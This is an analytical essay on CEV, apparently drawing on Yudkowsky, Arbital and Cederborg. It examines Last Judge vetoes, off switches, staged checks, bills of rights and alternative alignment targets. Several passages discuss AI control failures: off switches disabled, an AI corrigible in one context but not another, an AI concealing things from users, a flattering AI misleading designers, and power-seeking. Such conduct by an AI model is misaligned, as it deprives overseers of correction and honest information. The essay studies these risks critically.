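Unanimous results are suspicious only when we would expect some disagreement. If twenty runs all reject maximizing paperclips, that is no cause for concern, because almost any sound run would. On harder questions, a second team using a different AI would be a better check than another hundred runs by the first team, unless both teams had made the same mistake.

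### The Last Judge

These tests rely on measurements, so in 2004 Yudkowsky also considered having someone look at the result, either the programmers themselves or a Last Judge they would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would see the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure a judge would be necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Before launching the AI, its programmers would need to verify that it was much better than they were at checking whether an AI works sensibly. He hoped a fuller theory would settle whether a judge was needed as well.

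He was surer that the judge must not change a running CEV. He compared this to using a steering wheel, and forbade it because it would amount to taking over the world. He allowed an off switch because people are always free not to do something, and he thought stopping would leave humanity no worse off. For example, if the extrapolated future were excellent but abolished private property, rich programmers with a steering wheel could remove that one feature and keep the rest, but with only an off switch they would have to give up the whole future to protect their money.

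On Arbital, Yudkowsky adds that if the judge answers no (0), the programmers should learn nothing else. As an example, he puts the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would keep the details secret, but it would also give the judge a strong personal reason to answer yes (1).

The judge could find it very hard to decide whether to shut everything down. Yudkowsky imagines an outcome in which every individual, including babies, gets their own wishes. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human, so the AI might help babies develop into some quite different sort of mind. The judge would have to decide after seeing the weeping parents and reading wise philosophical arguments for letting the babies go their own way. Yudkowsky doubted that ten such questions would all be answered correctly.

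### The costs of looking

Anyone who looks at the result may be tempted to override it. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who find no glorious deaths in their extrapolated future and want to add some. He also imagines more virtuous Greeks who avoid this temptation by refusing to look. Their code behaves in a way they hadn't foreseen and turns their world into paperclips, which they could have prevented by looking once. A judge who can only approve or veto the result is a compromise between these dangers, but an imperfect one, because the Greeks could still appoint a judge known to love battle.

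The other drawback is that what the judge sees might take over the judge's mind, a danger Yudkowsky warned programmers about. If the loyalty creed had won over most of humanity, the judge would see the most attractive version that centuries of competition had produced.

Yudkowsky describes a mild experience of this in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009). He invented a fictional future in which he would feel out of place by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. For example, people there regard discussing science in public as we regard giving away the end of a film, so they have no textbooks. He found this world so seductive that he had to make a serious effort to resist it, and he began to think that perhaps textbooks really did take the fun out of science.

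He may have discovered something about learning, or he may have grown used to a bad idea. A Last Judge would face the same uncertainty with much more at stake, and the verdict might depend on how long the visit lasted, since someone who was horrified after an hour might be delighted after a month.

### An American of 1800

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Some would be horrified to see federal law forcing every state to treat black people as equals, instead of letting the white people in each state vote on it. The abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but few would be ready for MTV, and most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

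*Eutopia is Scary* concludes that something about our future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good that future is. But it also warns against treating shock as a sign of progress. Most possible changes make things worse, so most shocking futures are shocking because they are bad.

How much a judge's horror should count depends on how often sound results would also cause it. Suppose that 10% of results are corrupt, and that the judge would be horrified by 90% of corrupt results and 60% of sound ones. If the judge is horrified, the chance that the result is corrupt is

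(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The judge's horror raises the probability of corruption only from 10% to 14%. If the judge stayed calm, that would be stronger evidence, because it would lower the probability from 10% to about 3%.

Other judges would do better or worse:

| Corrupt results that horrify the judge | Sound results that horrify the judge | Chance of corruption if horrified | Chance of corruption if calm |
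|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 16% |

Choosing a tolerant judge might move us from the first row to the second, because such a judge would be horrified by fewer good futures but also by fewer bad ones. The third row describes an ideal judge, who is used to strange customs but still notices cruelty. In the last row, the judge finds corrupt results more attractive than sound ones, so approval suggests that the result is corrupt. An ancient Greek judge might be like this if the corrupt futures were full of heroic battles and the sound ones were peaceful. A judge might also be like this if they were vulnerable to the same idea that had corrupted the extrapolated population.

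Even weak evidence may be worth acting on when the stakes are high. Suppose a sound result is worth +1, a corrupt result −h, and no launch 0. Launching regardless of what the judge says is worth 0.9 − 0.1h on average. Launching only when the judge in the first row is calm is worth 0.36 − 0.01h on average, which is better whenever h is more than 6. The judge would be useful in that case, even though six in seven vetoes would stop a sound result.

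If h is more than 36, though, the programmers shouldn't launch even when the judge is calm. In Cederborg's first example, hell was 100 times as bad as the good future was good, so a 3% chance of it would be too high. These thresholds assume that nothing terrible happens if the programmers don't launch. The programmers might reasonably accept more risk if another team was about to build something worse.

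### An extrapolated judge

We could try to improve the judge by extrapolating them too, so that they understood the future they were judging. The judge in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is an ordinary person, but Cederborg considers an extrapolated one in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. He argues that this judge could approve of a terrible result even if everything worked as intended.

In his example, the designers extrapolate a man called Steve using a wrong assumption about what a human mind is. The resulting mind depends on the details of Steve's brain but isn't really a version of Steve, and it is intelligent enough to realise this. It dislikes the AI's goal, but because the mind doesn't come from a human, it is even more uncomfortable about interfering with a plan that humans made, so it approves the plan. The real Steve wouldn't have objected either, because he doesn't understand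 what is wrong with the goal.

Although the example is contrived, the same mistaken assumption could realistically affect the extrapolations of both humanity and the judge. The designers might try to make the judge more trustworthy by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced them. Cederborg points out that this could backfire, because a judge who understood the shared mistake would disapprove of the procedure, so the requirement would favour judges who didn't understand it. An ordinary, unextrapolated person avoids this problem but may be unable to understand what they are looking at.

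Cederborg also describes more mundane ways an off switch could fail. The switch might not work, and a team might launch a dangerous AI only because they trusted the switch. Reckless people certain of their goal might remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping the AI and they thought it was faulty, while a dangerous rival was close to launching. The last case is easy to imagine with the judge in the first row of the table. That judge would veto 63% of all results, so if results were independent, there would be a 25% chance of three vetoes in a row.

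Cederborg isn't against having a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but endangers a driver who thinks it protects against everything.

### How many tries?

After a veto, the programmers would probably want to change the design and try again. Yudkowsky considered starting with an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or with an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. But repeated vetoes can let the programmers choose the outcome they prefer, rather than just stop a bad one. Suppose one design in sixteen produces the future that the programmers secretly want, and they reject everything else. They have an 18% chance of getting it within three tries and a 64% chance within sixteen.

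Yudkowsky measures the programmers' influence over the future in bits. Choosing one of n designs takes log₂(n) bits, so three tries give them about 1.6 bits of influence and sixteen give them four. In 2004, he thought they should have at least three tries but be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. He gave no reason for choosing three except to joke that it was the traditional number. If the first try failed, he wanted them to rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

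On Arbital, he gives another reason to limit the number of tries, which applies even if the programmers have no selfish aims. If a team needs a dozen attempts, the one that passes will probably be the first "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". A judge who can see only six of a design's ten flaws will reject it until the team fixes those six, then approve it with the other four still there.

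A long series of failures is also evidence that the team's method is bad. Suppose half of all teams are careful and the rest are careless. Each design by a careful team has an 80% chance of being sound, a 15% chance of a visible flaw, and a 5% chance of a hidden one. For careless teams, the chances are 1%, 89%, and 10%. If the judge rejects only visible flaws, and we don't know which kind of team we have, the chance that a design that passes has a hidden flaw rises with the number of attempts it took.

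| First design to pass | Chance of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 43% |
| Third | 76% |
| Twelfth | 91% |

Most careful teams pass on the first try, so a team that is still trying after a failure is probably careless. With these invented numbers, even three tries are too many. If careful teams often made visible mistakes, an early failure would be weaker evidence of carelessness. But each failed attempt would still make the judge's eventual approval less reassuring, as long as careless teams fail more often than careful ones.

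Yudkowsky would also let the AI try a few variations of the extrapolation. He suggests varying how far it extrapolates people and trying the steps in two different orders. The AI should look only for coherence, search a small range of possibilities, and accept an adequate result instead of seeking the best one. A Last Judge should still check the answer. If none of the variations produced agreement, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the required sense, and stop.

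These rules make it hard for the programmers to steer the search toward the future they prefer. But they also favour any variation in which people agree, whatever the reason. Suppose humanity is still divided about outsiders after a short extrapolation, but the loyalty creed has united it after a longer one. The AI would choose the longer one.

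## Which safeguards do proponents offer, and do they hold?

A population that had adopted the loyalty creed could pass many of these tests, and a Last Judge might approve of what the population wanted. Yudkowsky therefore also proposed limiting what the AI may do with the result, so that an unnoticed error would do less harm.

### A strong "stop" and a weak "do this"

Our distant future selves might be much wiser than we are, or they might have gone badly astray, and we couldn't easily tell which. Yudkowsky would make it easier for them to stop things than to start them. They could protect the cheesecakes, for example, but couldn't make anyone eat them. The more possible futures a wish would exclude, the more agreement the AI needs. It needs little agreement to rule out a few futures, even when the warning comes from very distant selves, but a lot to steer humanity into one particular future.

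The AI would need very strong agreement before it brought about one particular future. This requirement protects people fairly well from a bad idea that demands action. If the extrapolated population became successionists, who want AI to replace humanity, they would be asking for one particular future, so the requirement would apply.

But a harmful idea can also work through prohibitions, as when followers of the loyalty creed stop the AI from helping outsiders. It can be unclear which side is asking for a prohibition. In 1750, abolitionists wanted to stop people from owning slaves, and slaveholders wanted to stop anyone from interfering with their property.

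Yudkowsky's rule partly deals with this, because a broad prohibition excludes more futures than a narrow one and so needs more agreement. A ban on all criticism of the creed should be about as hard to get as a positive order. The creed's followers could get around the rule by asking for many narrow bans. If each ban ruled out 1% of the remaining futures, 37% of the original futures would be left after 100 bans and about 1% after 460. The AI would then have steered humanity into a small range of futures using only prohibitions. To avoid this, it would have to judge the bans together and have a sensible way to count futures.

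Letting any small group stop a plan it strongly opposes also blocks good changes. If 100 such groups each had an independent 5% chance of strongly opposing a plan, the plan would go ahead only 0.6% of the time.

### Acting only on agreement

Yudkowsky would also have the AI leave open whatever people don't agree on. He guesses that humanity would want it to give "emergency first aid" and settle for good-enough solutions, without deciding our future for us. As people became wiser and their decisions came closer to their volitions, their direct votes would replace the AI's predictions.

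A modest AI needs a less accurate extrapolation. Yudkowsky expects people to agree most about the most obvious needs, so a rough model of humanity might be enough to identify them. He also thinks the AI should not reveal its reasoning, because people ought to work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves for answers. This secrecy would help stop a creed that had persuaded the modelled people from spreading to living people, but it would also prevent living people from examining the reasons and finding the mistake.

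Arbital describes what the AI might do when even one person's preferences conflict. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained the circularity, it could fall back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

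This is a sensible response to Marcello's worry about the order of arguments, because the AI disregards any answer that depends on how it explains things. It doesn't help with an idea that persuades people however the AI explains things.

Another objection is that people may agree on very little. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises CEV for suggesting that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. If some disagreements have other causes, they will remain after extrapolation, and the AI will have less to act on.

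A reader of Soares (2022), *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, was more hopeful. He expected people to agree much more about whether slavery is wrong than about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and thought that in a large universe people who want different lives could live them. This seems right for wishes about one's own life, but it doesn't settle what to do about people who want to own slaves. If the AI left that question open, the slaves would be harmed.

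### Letting the procedure rewrite itself

Yudkowsky's safeguard against mistakes in CEV is its power to replace itself. He complained that other plans for AI morality listed a few great principles and never asked what would happen if those principles were wrong. Under CEV, if people will later regret a mistake the programmers made, the AI should predict this and correct the mistake before anyone suffers from it. In his words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." If the extrapolated people didn't want CEV at all, the AI would replace itself with something they did want or shut down.

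This safeguard works when the extrapolated people can recognise the mistake. Suppose the programmers had forgotten to say what should happen to people with dementia. Billions of modelled people would have parents or friends with dementia, and many would notice the omission. The loyalty creed is harder to correct because its followers think it is an improvement. They won't object to it, and they may write it into the successor.

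How much this matters depends on whether they can make a rule permanent. Suppose that each time the extrapolated people revise the procedure, they have a 30% chance of correcting a certain flaw and a 10% chance of adopting a permanent rule that protects it. They will eventually correct it with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%,

and otherwise it will last forever. If the flaw makes its own correction less likely, so that the 30% falls to 5%, they will correct it only a third of the time. But if they couldn't make anything permanent, even a 5% chance each time would give them a 92% chance of correcting it within 50 revisions.

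Yudkowsky takes the rules on agreement and influence out of the initial dynamic, at least provisionally, which makes it harder to judge whether the safeguards hold. He would still require compromise over ordinary rules, but a sufficiently strong majority might be able to replace the whole procedure.

In the simple model of the loyalty creed, one person in a thousand adopts the creed each year and nobody gives it up. Its followers become a majority after about 700 subjective years and reach 90% after about 2,300, so requiring 90% agreement to rewrite the procedure, rather than a simple majority, would delay them by about 1,600 years. But under the 90% rule, followers could block any reform they disliked once they made up 10% of the population, which takes only 105 years. Requiring broad agreement therefore protects a sound procedure from a creed that spreads later, but it also makes any flaws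 in the original procedure harder to fix.

An early rewrite would give the creed less time to spread, but it would also give people less time to outgrow their present mistakes, which is the reason for extrapolating their volition.

### The staged check

The safeguards so far depend on humanity's extrapolated wishes being mostly decent. Arbital's section on the "Selfish bastards" problem considers what the people who build or fund the AI should do if those wishes aren't. In its example, the extrapolation is correct, but 90% of people would like to own artificial people as slaves, and they want this strongly enough to outweigh the minority's objections.

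The contributors' usual reasons for sharing power are then much weaker. They wanted to be fair to everyone, but the artificial people deserve fairness too. They also wanted to defer to a wiser process, but this one isn't wiser by their own standards. Taking control wouldn't betray their supporters, because the 90% never supported the project. But if the contributors took control, there would have been no point in building CEV.

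In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI first extrapolates the volition of everyone alive. It then extrapolates only the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors' CEV can approve or reject everyone's CEV but can't amend it. If it approves, the AI goes ahead. If it rejects, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others' wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback too. If it rejects that as well, the AI shuts down safely.

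Yudkowsky sees a kind of poetic justice in the fallback. Suppose Alice complains that the AI ignored the part of her that would have ignored everyone else. If it is acceptable to override people whenever you have the power, she has no grounds for complaint, and if it isn't, that part of her was in the wrong.

The check also gives the contributors little direct power. Their two votes can lead only to everyone's CEV, the fallback or a shutdown. Choosing among these three outcomes gives them as much influence as three tries would give the programmers, as long as the modelled people don't adjust their wishes to pass the vote.

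The check may fail if both groups have adopted the same idea. If the contributors also hold the loyalty creed, their CEV will approve the result at the first vote, and the AI will never try the fallback.

Whether this happens depends on how the idea spreads. If each person arrives at the creed independently and with the same probability, it will be about as common among the contributors as among everyone else. But if it spreads only by contact, starting with eight people out of eight billion, and the AI extrapolates 1,000 contributors separately, the chance that they include one of the eight is about one in a million. The contributors would probably stay free of the creed and could reject it, so the check would work well against an idea that is catchy but hard to invent. The weak point is the vote itself, because the contributors have to learn what everyone else wants, and perhaps why, before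 they can judge it, and they might find the reasons convincing.

The contributors also aren't a random sample of humanity. If Kulveit is right, people who build AI have a special motive to believe that AI replacing us would be good. If the contributors' CEV came to include this belief, it might reject every future in which humans stay in charge, and the AI would then shut down. That would be a great loss but not a disaster. Corrupted contributors can block a good result, but a bad one can only get through if everyone's CEV or the fallback proposes it.

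The fallback depends on who counts as "others". If the creed's followers see humanity as their group and animals as outsiders, they care about all other humans, and a filter that tests only for concern about humans would let them through. It might also let through a fanatic who believes that pain will save heretics' souls, since he cares about their welfare in his way. The programmers would have to decide whether that kind of caring is enough.

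### Should there be a bill of rights?

A simpler way to prevent slavery would be to forbid it in the initial dynamic. A reader suggested something like this in 2004 because he was uncomfortable that a majority could decide such things. Yudkowsky replied that the discomfort came from believing that some rights hold regardless of what anyone thinks, and that the AI could learn of these rights only from people who believe in them. If most of extrapolated humanity didn't share that belief, Yudkowsky saw no way to enforce the rights that wouldn't amount to taking over the world.

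Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to worry about ruining the future by mistake. He would advise them to extrapolate everyone's volition instead of writing in their own principles. They would give the same advice to an atheist like him, and he thinks he should follow it.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes this as a story in which the atheist and the fundamentalists discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. But the argument only requires them to agree on a procedure, and each side can still expect that procedure to prove its views right.

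Yudkowsky also doubted his own judgement, saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The United States Constitution gives some support for this doubt, since its drafters ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights himself, even though he expected that if CEV's successor had one, the majority would say afterwards that those rights should never have depended on a vote.

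The case for including one right is stronger than the case for including ten. If each right had an independent 70% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only 3% of the time. Programmers could instead include only the one they were surest of, such as a rule that nobody may create a mind in order to torture it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this rule is a mistake, which would lose 1% of the value of a good future, and a 0.1% chance that it would prevent a hell 100 times as bad as the good future is good. The expected loss is then 0.05% of the value of a good future, and the expected benefit is 10%, which is 200 times as much. These numbers are invented, but the rule would be worth having under a wide range of others.

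We also can't rely on people's good intentions to make such a rule unnecessary. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg argues that someone who sincerely tries to do good, and succeeds, can be very dangerous to other people. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" might make a fanatic more devoted to punishing heretics.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes a more general protection than a ban on torture. The AI would ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the heretics wouldn't have to make concessions to avoid punishment. The rule also treats everyone alike, so the programmers wouldn't be favouring themselves.

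The soul-saving fanatic might say he is concerned for Steve's well-being. Cederborg thinks almost any common-sense reading of the words would exclude him, and that seems right for people today. But the programmers would have to make sure that a population with very different common sense couldn't reinterpret those words.

*Position* proposes a different set of fixed limits for AI, on the grounds that a fair procedure among people with bad values may endorse those values. The system should be as competent as it can while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and it should refuse any task it can't do within those limits.

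*Position* argues that honesty has to be a constraint because an AI that only pursued good outcomes would learn that comforting lies often help people. CEV could have the same problem. Yudkowsky lists quietly moving the diamond into the box Fred asked for as one way to help him. That seems harmless, but an AI that is sure it knows what Fred really wants might find many reasons to keep things from him, making it harder for him to notice if the AI was wrong.

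Lawfulness is a more doubtful choice. *Position* doesn't claim that every law is just, and its main concern is that rules apply predictably and to everyone. But an AI that refused to help people evade the courts might have refused to help a slave escape in 1750.

A commenter on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* questioned the distinction behind Yudkowsky's refusal, arguing that no way of extrapolating people is neutral, so whoever picks the procedure is already acting on their own values. Yudkowsky had admitted as much in 2004, when he wrote that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision." The programmers would therefore already have influence, and a bill of rights would increase it. This is a good reason to allow a very short list of rights, perhaps one that expires once people can vote directly, but not a long one, since each added right is another that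 the programmers could get wrong.

### A limited AI first

Yudkowsky's most cautious advice is not to begin with CEV. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why an AI that carries out limited orders might be easier to make safe, an improvement it describes as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Such an AI can ask its users what they mean before and during a task, needs only enough power to complete the task, and can stop when it has finished. Its builders also have less to explain. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything that matters.

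A limited AI might also avoid some of the dangers of persuasion. One type might know a great deal about physics and engineering but model human minds only in very limited ways, so it would be poor at finding the arguments most likely to fool Fred. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, puts the general principle as "don't run the search", rather than trying to ensure that the search gives the right answer. CEV can't follow this principle because it has to model people's minds to extrapolate them.

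*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows how an ambitious goal can fail even when it includes the right things. Suppose an AI running a kitchen gets a score that rises with the number of meals it prepares and with customer satisfaction. It may still get the highest score physically possible by preparing as many meals as it can and satisfying nobody. In the paper's toy models, catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about the AI's goals, though the models don't show how likely it is. An AI that stopped after making 100 decent meals would have less reason to go to that extreme.

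However, limits are hard to enforce. Yudkowsky points out that more power is useful for almost any goal, so the builders would have to block many different ways the AI could seek it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, suggests giving an AI a small set of values that make it accept correction and shutdown, instead of specifying everything people care about. His earlier work found that alignment becomes inherently harder as the number of objectives grows.

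In the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano doubted that limited orders would make an AI much safer. He argued that an AI that needed a person's instructions for every important decision would be far too slow, and that one that usually predicted those instructions would be nearly as safe. Nobody would order it to kill them, so it would rarely predict that order. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that asking a cautious AI to make a burrito is much easier than getting it to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. A powerful AI might also find a plan that a person would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. The more an AI relies on predicted approval, the more its safety depends on the kind of prediction that can go wrong in CEV.

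Even a limited AI that worked perfectly would give its users a lot of power. *Task-directed AGI* warns that they would face temptation for as long as they used the AI, whereas the builders of an autonomous AI face temptation mainly during development. The users of a limited AI might, for example, use it to change other people's values before anyone ran CEV.

Soares hopes a team could use its first AI to end the immediate danger and then leave humanity plenty of time to choose a good way of shaping the future. He wants to keep anyone from locking in their present morals, which the Romans would have done if they could. Taking time should help people find mistakes in CEV before they rely on it. But real people's values can drift while they wait, and CEV would start from whatever values they had by then. Soares suggests the wait could be short if people running on computers did much of the thinking.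 That would save calendar time but not subjective time, and the spread of the loyalty creed depends on subjective time.

The builders would probably also ask their first AI to help them design CEV. According to a comment linked to *corrigibility could make things worse*, an AI might accept correction completely in one context and not at all in another. For example, it might let the builders correct it when they asked it to stop a rival project, but not when they discussed what goal a later AI should have. Its good record on the first task would then give them a false reason to trust its advice about CEV's initial dynamic.

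## What do critics propose instead?

Yudkowsky's safeguards still rely on an AI to predict how everyone's values would develop, and many critics would change this. Some would have the AI predict less of that development, or none, because that is when the loyalty creed spreads. Others would limit how much people's wishes can affect someone else, shelter the people who are reflecting, or have living people do the reflecting.

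### Blending present values

In *Coherent aggregated volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using people's actual wishes instead of their extrapolated ones. His AI would look for a compact, consistent set of values close to those that humanity already holds. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, illustrate the difference with Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. CEV would exclude the desire to kill because Bob wants to be nonviolent. Goertzel's AI would exclude it because few people share it and it fits badly with humanity's other values.

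Goertzel's AI skips the imagined development, so nothing can go wrong during it. But it protects common prejudices more than CEV does. If most people hated Martians and wished they didn't, CEV would follow the wish, while Goertzel's AI might keep the hatred because it was so widespread.

Goertzel later found that people took "aggregated" to mean averaged, so he and Pitt prefer the word "blend". If half a town wants quiet and the other half wants nightlife, an average would be moderate noise everywhere, but a blend might be quiet streets around a lively square. Everyone has to agree that the blend keeps enough of what matters to them.

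Goertzel and Pitt want people to do this blending themselves. They base their proposal on a method from Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems*, and they credit the method with helping to end apartheid peacefully. People who deeply disagree explore possible futures together in great detail. They form bonds as they work, and discussing concrete situations makes them hold their abstract ideas about each other less rigidly. To do this worldwide, Goertzel and Pitt would build internet tools for long conversations between people who would not normally meet, with moderators who remove insults. An AI might eventually act as moderator, or collect anonymous opinions, summarise them and send the summary back for another round.

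The critics concede that such discussions may involve much of the same extrapolation as CEV, but people would do it openly rather than leaving it to a specialised program. They think any program would depend on its designers' subjective choices, and they see little reason to expect its results to converge or make sense to anyone.

Experiments on moderated discussion give the critics some support, since people in mixed groups often move closer together. But an AI that wrote the summaries for billions of people would have more influence over them than any propagandist. Requiring everyone to accept the blend of values would also have given the slaveholders of 1750 a veto over abolition. South Africa's white leaders accepted the end of apartheid, but they faced sanctions and unrest if they refused. A slaveholder might face no such pressure when deciding the goals of a superintelligence.

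Stuart Armstrong, who told the story of Mahatma Armstrong, proposed a different way to use present values in a 2019 research agenda. It starts with the small comparisons people constantly make in their heads. For example, Fred might imagine a friend catching him in a lie and think how much worse that would be than telling the truth. Armstrong calls this judgement a partial preference because it compares two situations and leaves out most of the world. His AI would find Fred's partial preferences, fill some gaps with short hypothetical questions, and combine everything into one ranking of outcomes. It would consider how strongly Fred holds each preference and what he thinks about his own preferences.

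The short questions are meant to reveal what Fred thinks without changing him much, so he avoids the kind of changes that led to Armstrong 7. But the method for combining his preferences then has to resolve many of the conflicts he would otherwise have resolved through reflection. A man in 1750 might pity the people he enslaved and also want to keep his income. If he had never tried to reconcile the two, the AI's weights would determine which prevailed, and the programmers would have chosen many of those weights.

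### Stopping early, or not starting

The LessWrong participant who wanted to extrapolate people only a moderate distance also proposed settling any remaining conflicts between their values by asking which option better served evolutionary fitness, as long as the population didn't grow too fast. He liked fitness because it is clearly defined, but that doesn't make it a good guide to what people should want. This rule would favour a religion that encourages marriage and forbids contraception over one that teaches kindness to strangers.

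Stopping early also doesn't separate good ideas from bad ones. If opposition to slavery and the loyalty creed each win over one person in a thousand every year, and nobody gives up either, a 100-year extrapolation will end with each held by about 10% of the population.

Some critics see no need to extrapolate people's wishes. In one LessWrong argument, a critic doubted that humans have a coherent volition to find. A defender of CEV told him to send over all the money in his bank account, since he apparently wouldn't mind. The critic answered that he wanted to keep his money now, whatever an idealised version of him might want. He said someone might one day persuade him to give it away, but that this didn't matter to him yet.

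An AI that followed instructions could respect such a preference without any theory of what the critic would come to want. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argued that this kind of AI is easier to build than one with humanity's values. He also thought it was more likely to be built, because developers would rather have AI serve their own goals than everyone's.

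An instruction-following AI would have no simulated population for the loyalty creed to take over, but the creed could still take over the people giving the instructions, who would have the AI's power behind them. Thomas Cederborg replied that such an AI might also just postpone the problem, since Yudkowsky himself plans to build a limited AI before attempting CEV. The commenter largely agreed. He hoped the first AI would help people design the later one, but shared another researcher's worry that a flattering AI and rushed people could easily spoil that work.

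Cederborg thinks the people in charge can't delegate to their obedient AI the job of working out what goal a later AI should have. People disagree about what they want and about how to settle their disagreements, so "What does humanity want?" has no answer until somebody picks a method. If the AI gives an answer, either its designers had already picked a method or it used one that nobody intended.

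Cederborg is right that the AI can't choose a standard without being given one, directly or indirectly. But it could help people see the consequences of a standard they were considering. It wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to work out that, in Yudkowsky's parliament, 1% of voters could extort everything from the rest.

Even that help has risks. Cederborg imagines a designer called Allan whose AI slightly misunderstands what it means to explain something. The misunderstanding might do no harm while the AI shuts down rival projects, but then badly mislead Allan when the two discuss humanity's values. The AI would have no reason to notice, because it wouldn't know which conclusions were bad.

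Allan might also have to hurry. Suppose the United Nations Security Council controls the AI, and its members agree on a goal for a permanent successor but want more time to check it. If a new political movement took over one of the five countries with a veto, it could block the launch indefinitely, so the current governments would have a reason to launch before they finished checking.

### A say over wishes about oneself

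Cederborg's proposal came from studying why different ways of combining people's wishes go wrong. One way is to choose the option that would beat every other in a two-way vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, an AI following this rule will hurt the minority as much as it can. Voters in an ordinary democracy would rarely start a civil war over something they barely care about, but the majority would lose nothing by persecuting people through a superintelligence.

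Another way is to rescale everyone's wishes so that they vary by the same amount, then add them up. This sounds fair, but *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows that it can hand the world to one very unusual person. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, and he rates his favourite at 1 and all the others at 0. An ordinary person rates half of them at 1 and half at 0. After the AI rescales both sets of ratings to have a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary person's good and bad outcomes are 2 points apart, but the unusual man's favourite is about √n points above everything else. If m ordinary people all hate that favourite, he still outvotes them whenever

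√n > 2m.

He needs about 2.6 × 10^20 possible outcomes against eight billion people, and a superintelligence choosing what to do with the universe would have far more.

Trying to prevent all this by allowing only actions that make nobody worse off would leave the AI with no permitted options. Cederborg points out that among billions of people, every action, including doing nothing, will make somebody worse off.

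He blames all these failures on individuals' lack of influence over what the AI wants for them. He compares groups and their members to people and their cells. A man called Gregg might want to move his mind into a computer and leave no living cells behind. An AI that helped him would kill all his cells without misunderstanding him. Similarly, an AI could do exactly what a group wants and still be terrible for its members.

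Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a wish about a person unless the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. This is the rule that would protect heretics from the fanatics. He illustrates it with Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, and this is the only disagreement. An AI that does what the group wants would have to change Dave, but under Cederborg's rule it would leave him alone.

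The rule also works well against the hostile minority in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose again that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. The AI would now ignore that wish, so a fanatic who won the imaginary lottery could perhaps keep all the resources for himself, which is worth 0 to the others. The lottery would then be worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

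to them. They would reject any deal worse than 0.99, so the fanatics could bargain for about 1% of the future, like any other group of their size.

This proposal would also have given a good result in 1750. A slaveholder's wish to own someone is a wish about that person, who wouldn't approve of it, so the AI would ignore it even if most people favoured slavery. That is a better result than blending or stopping early would give, and reaching it doesn't require predicting how anyone's morality will improve, although enslaved people must be counted among those with a say.

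That is also where the rule is weakest. It doesn't cover animals, or minds the AI might create later. A man who wanted to create animals to torment them could threaten vegans much as the fanatics threatened heretics. Some wishes also aren't about anybody. A sect that wanted to turn the whole planet into a cathedral might have no opinion about the people living there. The programmers would have to decide whether such a wish counts as being about everyone it would kill.

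The second condition also relies on Steve's judgement. If the AI asks an extrapolated Steve who has converted to the fanatics' religion, he may approve of his own punishment. Asking the present Steve would avoid this, but he might reject wishes he would later be grateful for. Cederborg says only that an AI must give people this kind of influence to be safe, and that doing so is far from enough.

Other readers doubted that the problem needs such a general solution. One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested excluding fanatics, who are unpopular enough that few people would object. He guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after reflecting properly. He also thought that future minds designed for happiness might be capable of about as much joy as suffering. If so, a hell would be only as bad as a good future is good, and fanatics would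 have to make up half the population to extort everything. Cederborg replied that the parliament would still give the most extra influence to whoever most wanted to hurt others, even in a population without religion.

Another suggestion was to give people more influence within their own boundaries, as they have in their homes or countries. Cederborg noticed that boundaries alone don't protect anyone. They help only if the person inside controls what happens there. In his example of the lesser punishment, the AI creates billions of separate places, each with its own rules and each designed to torment a particular heretic.

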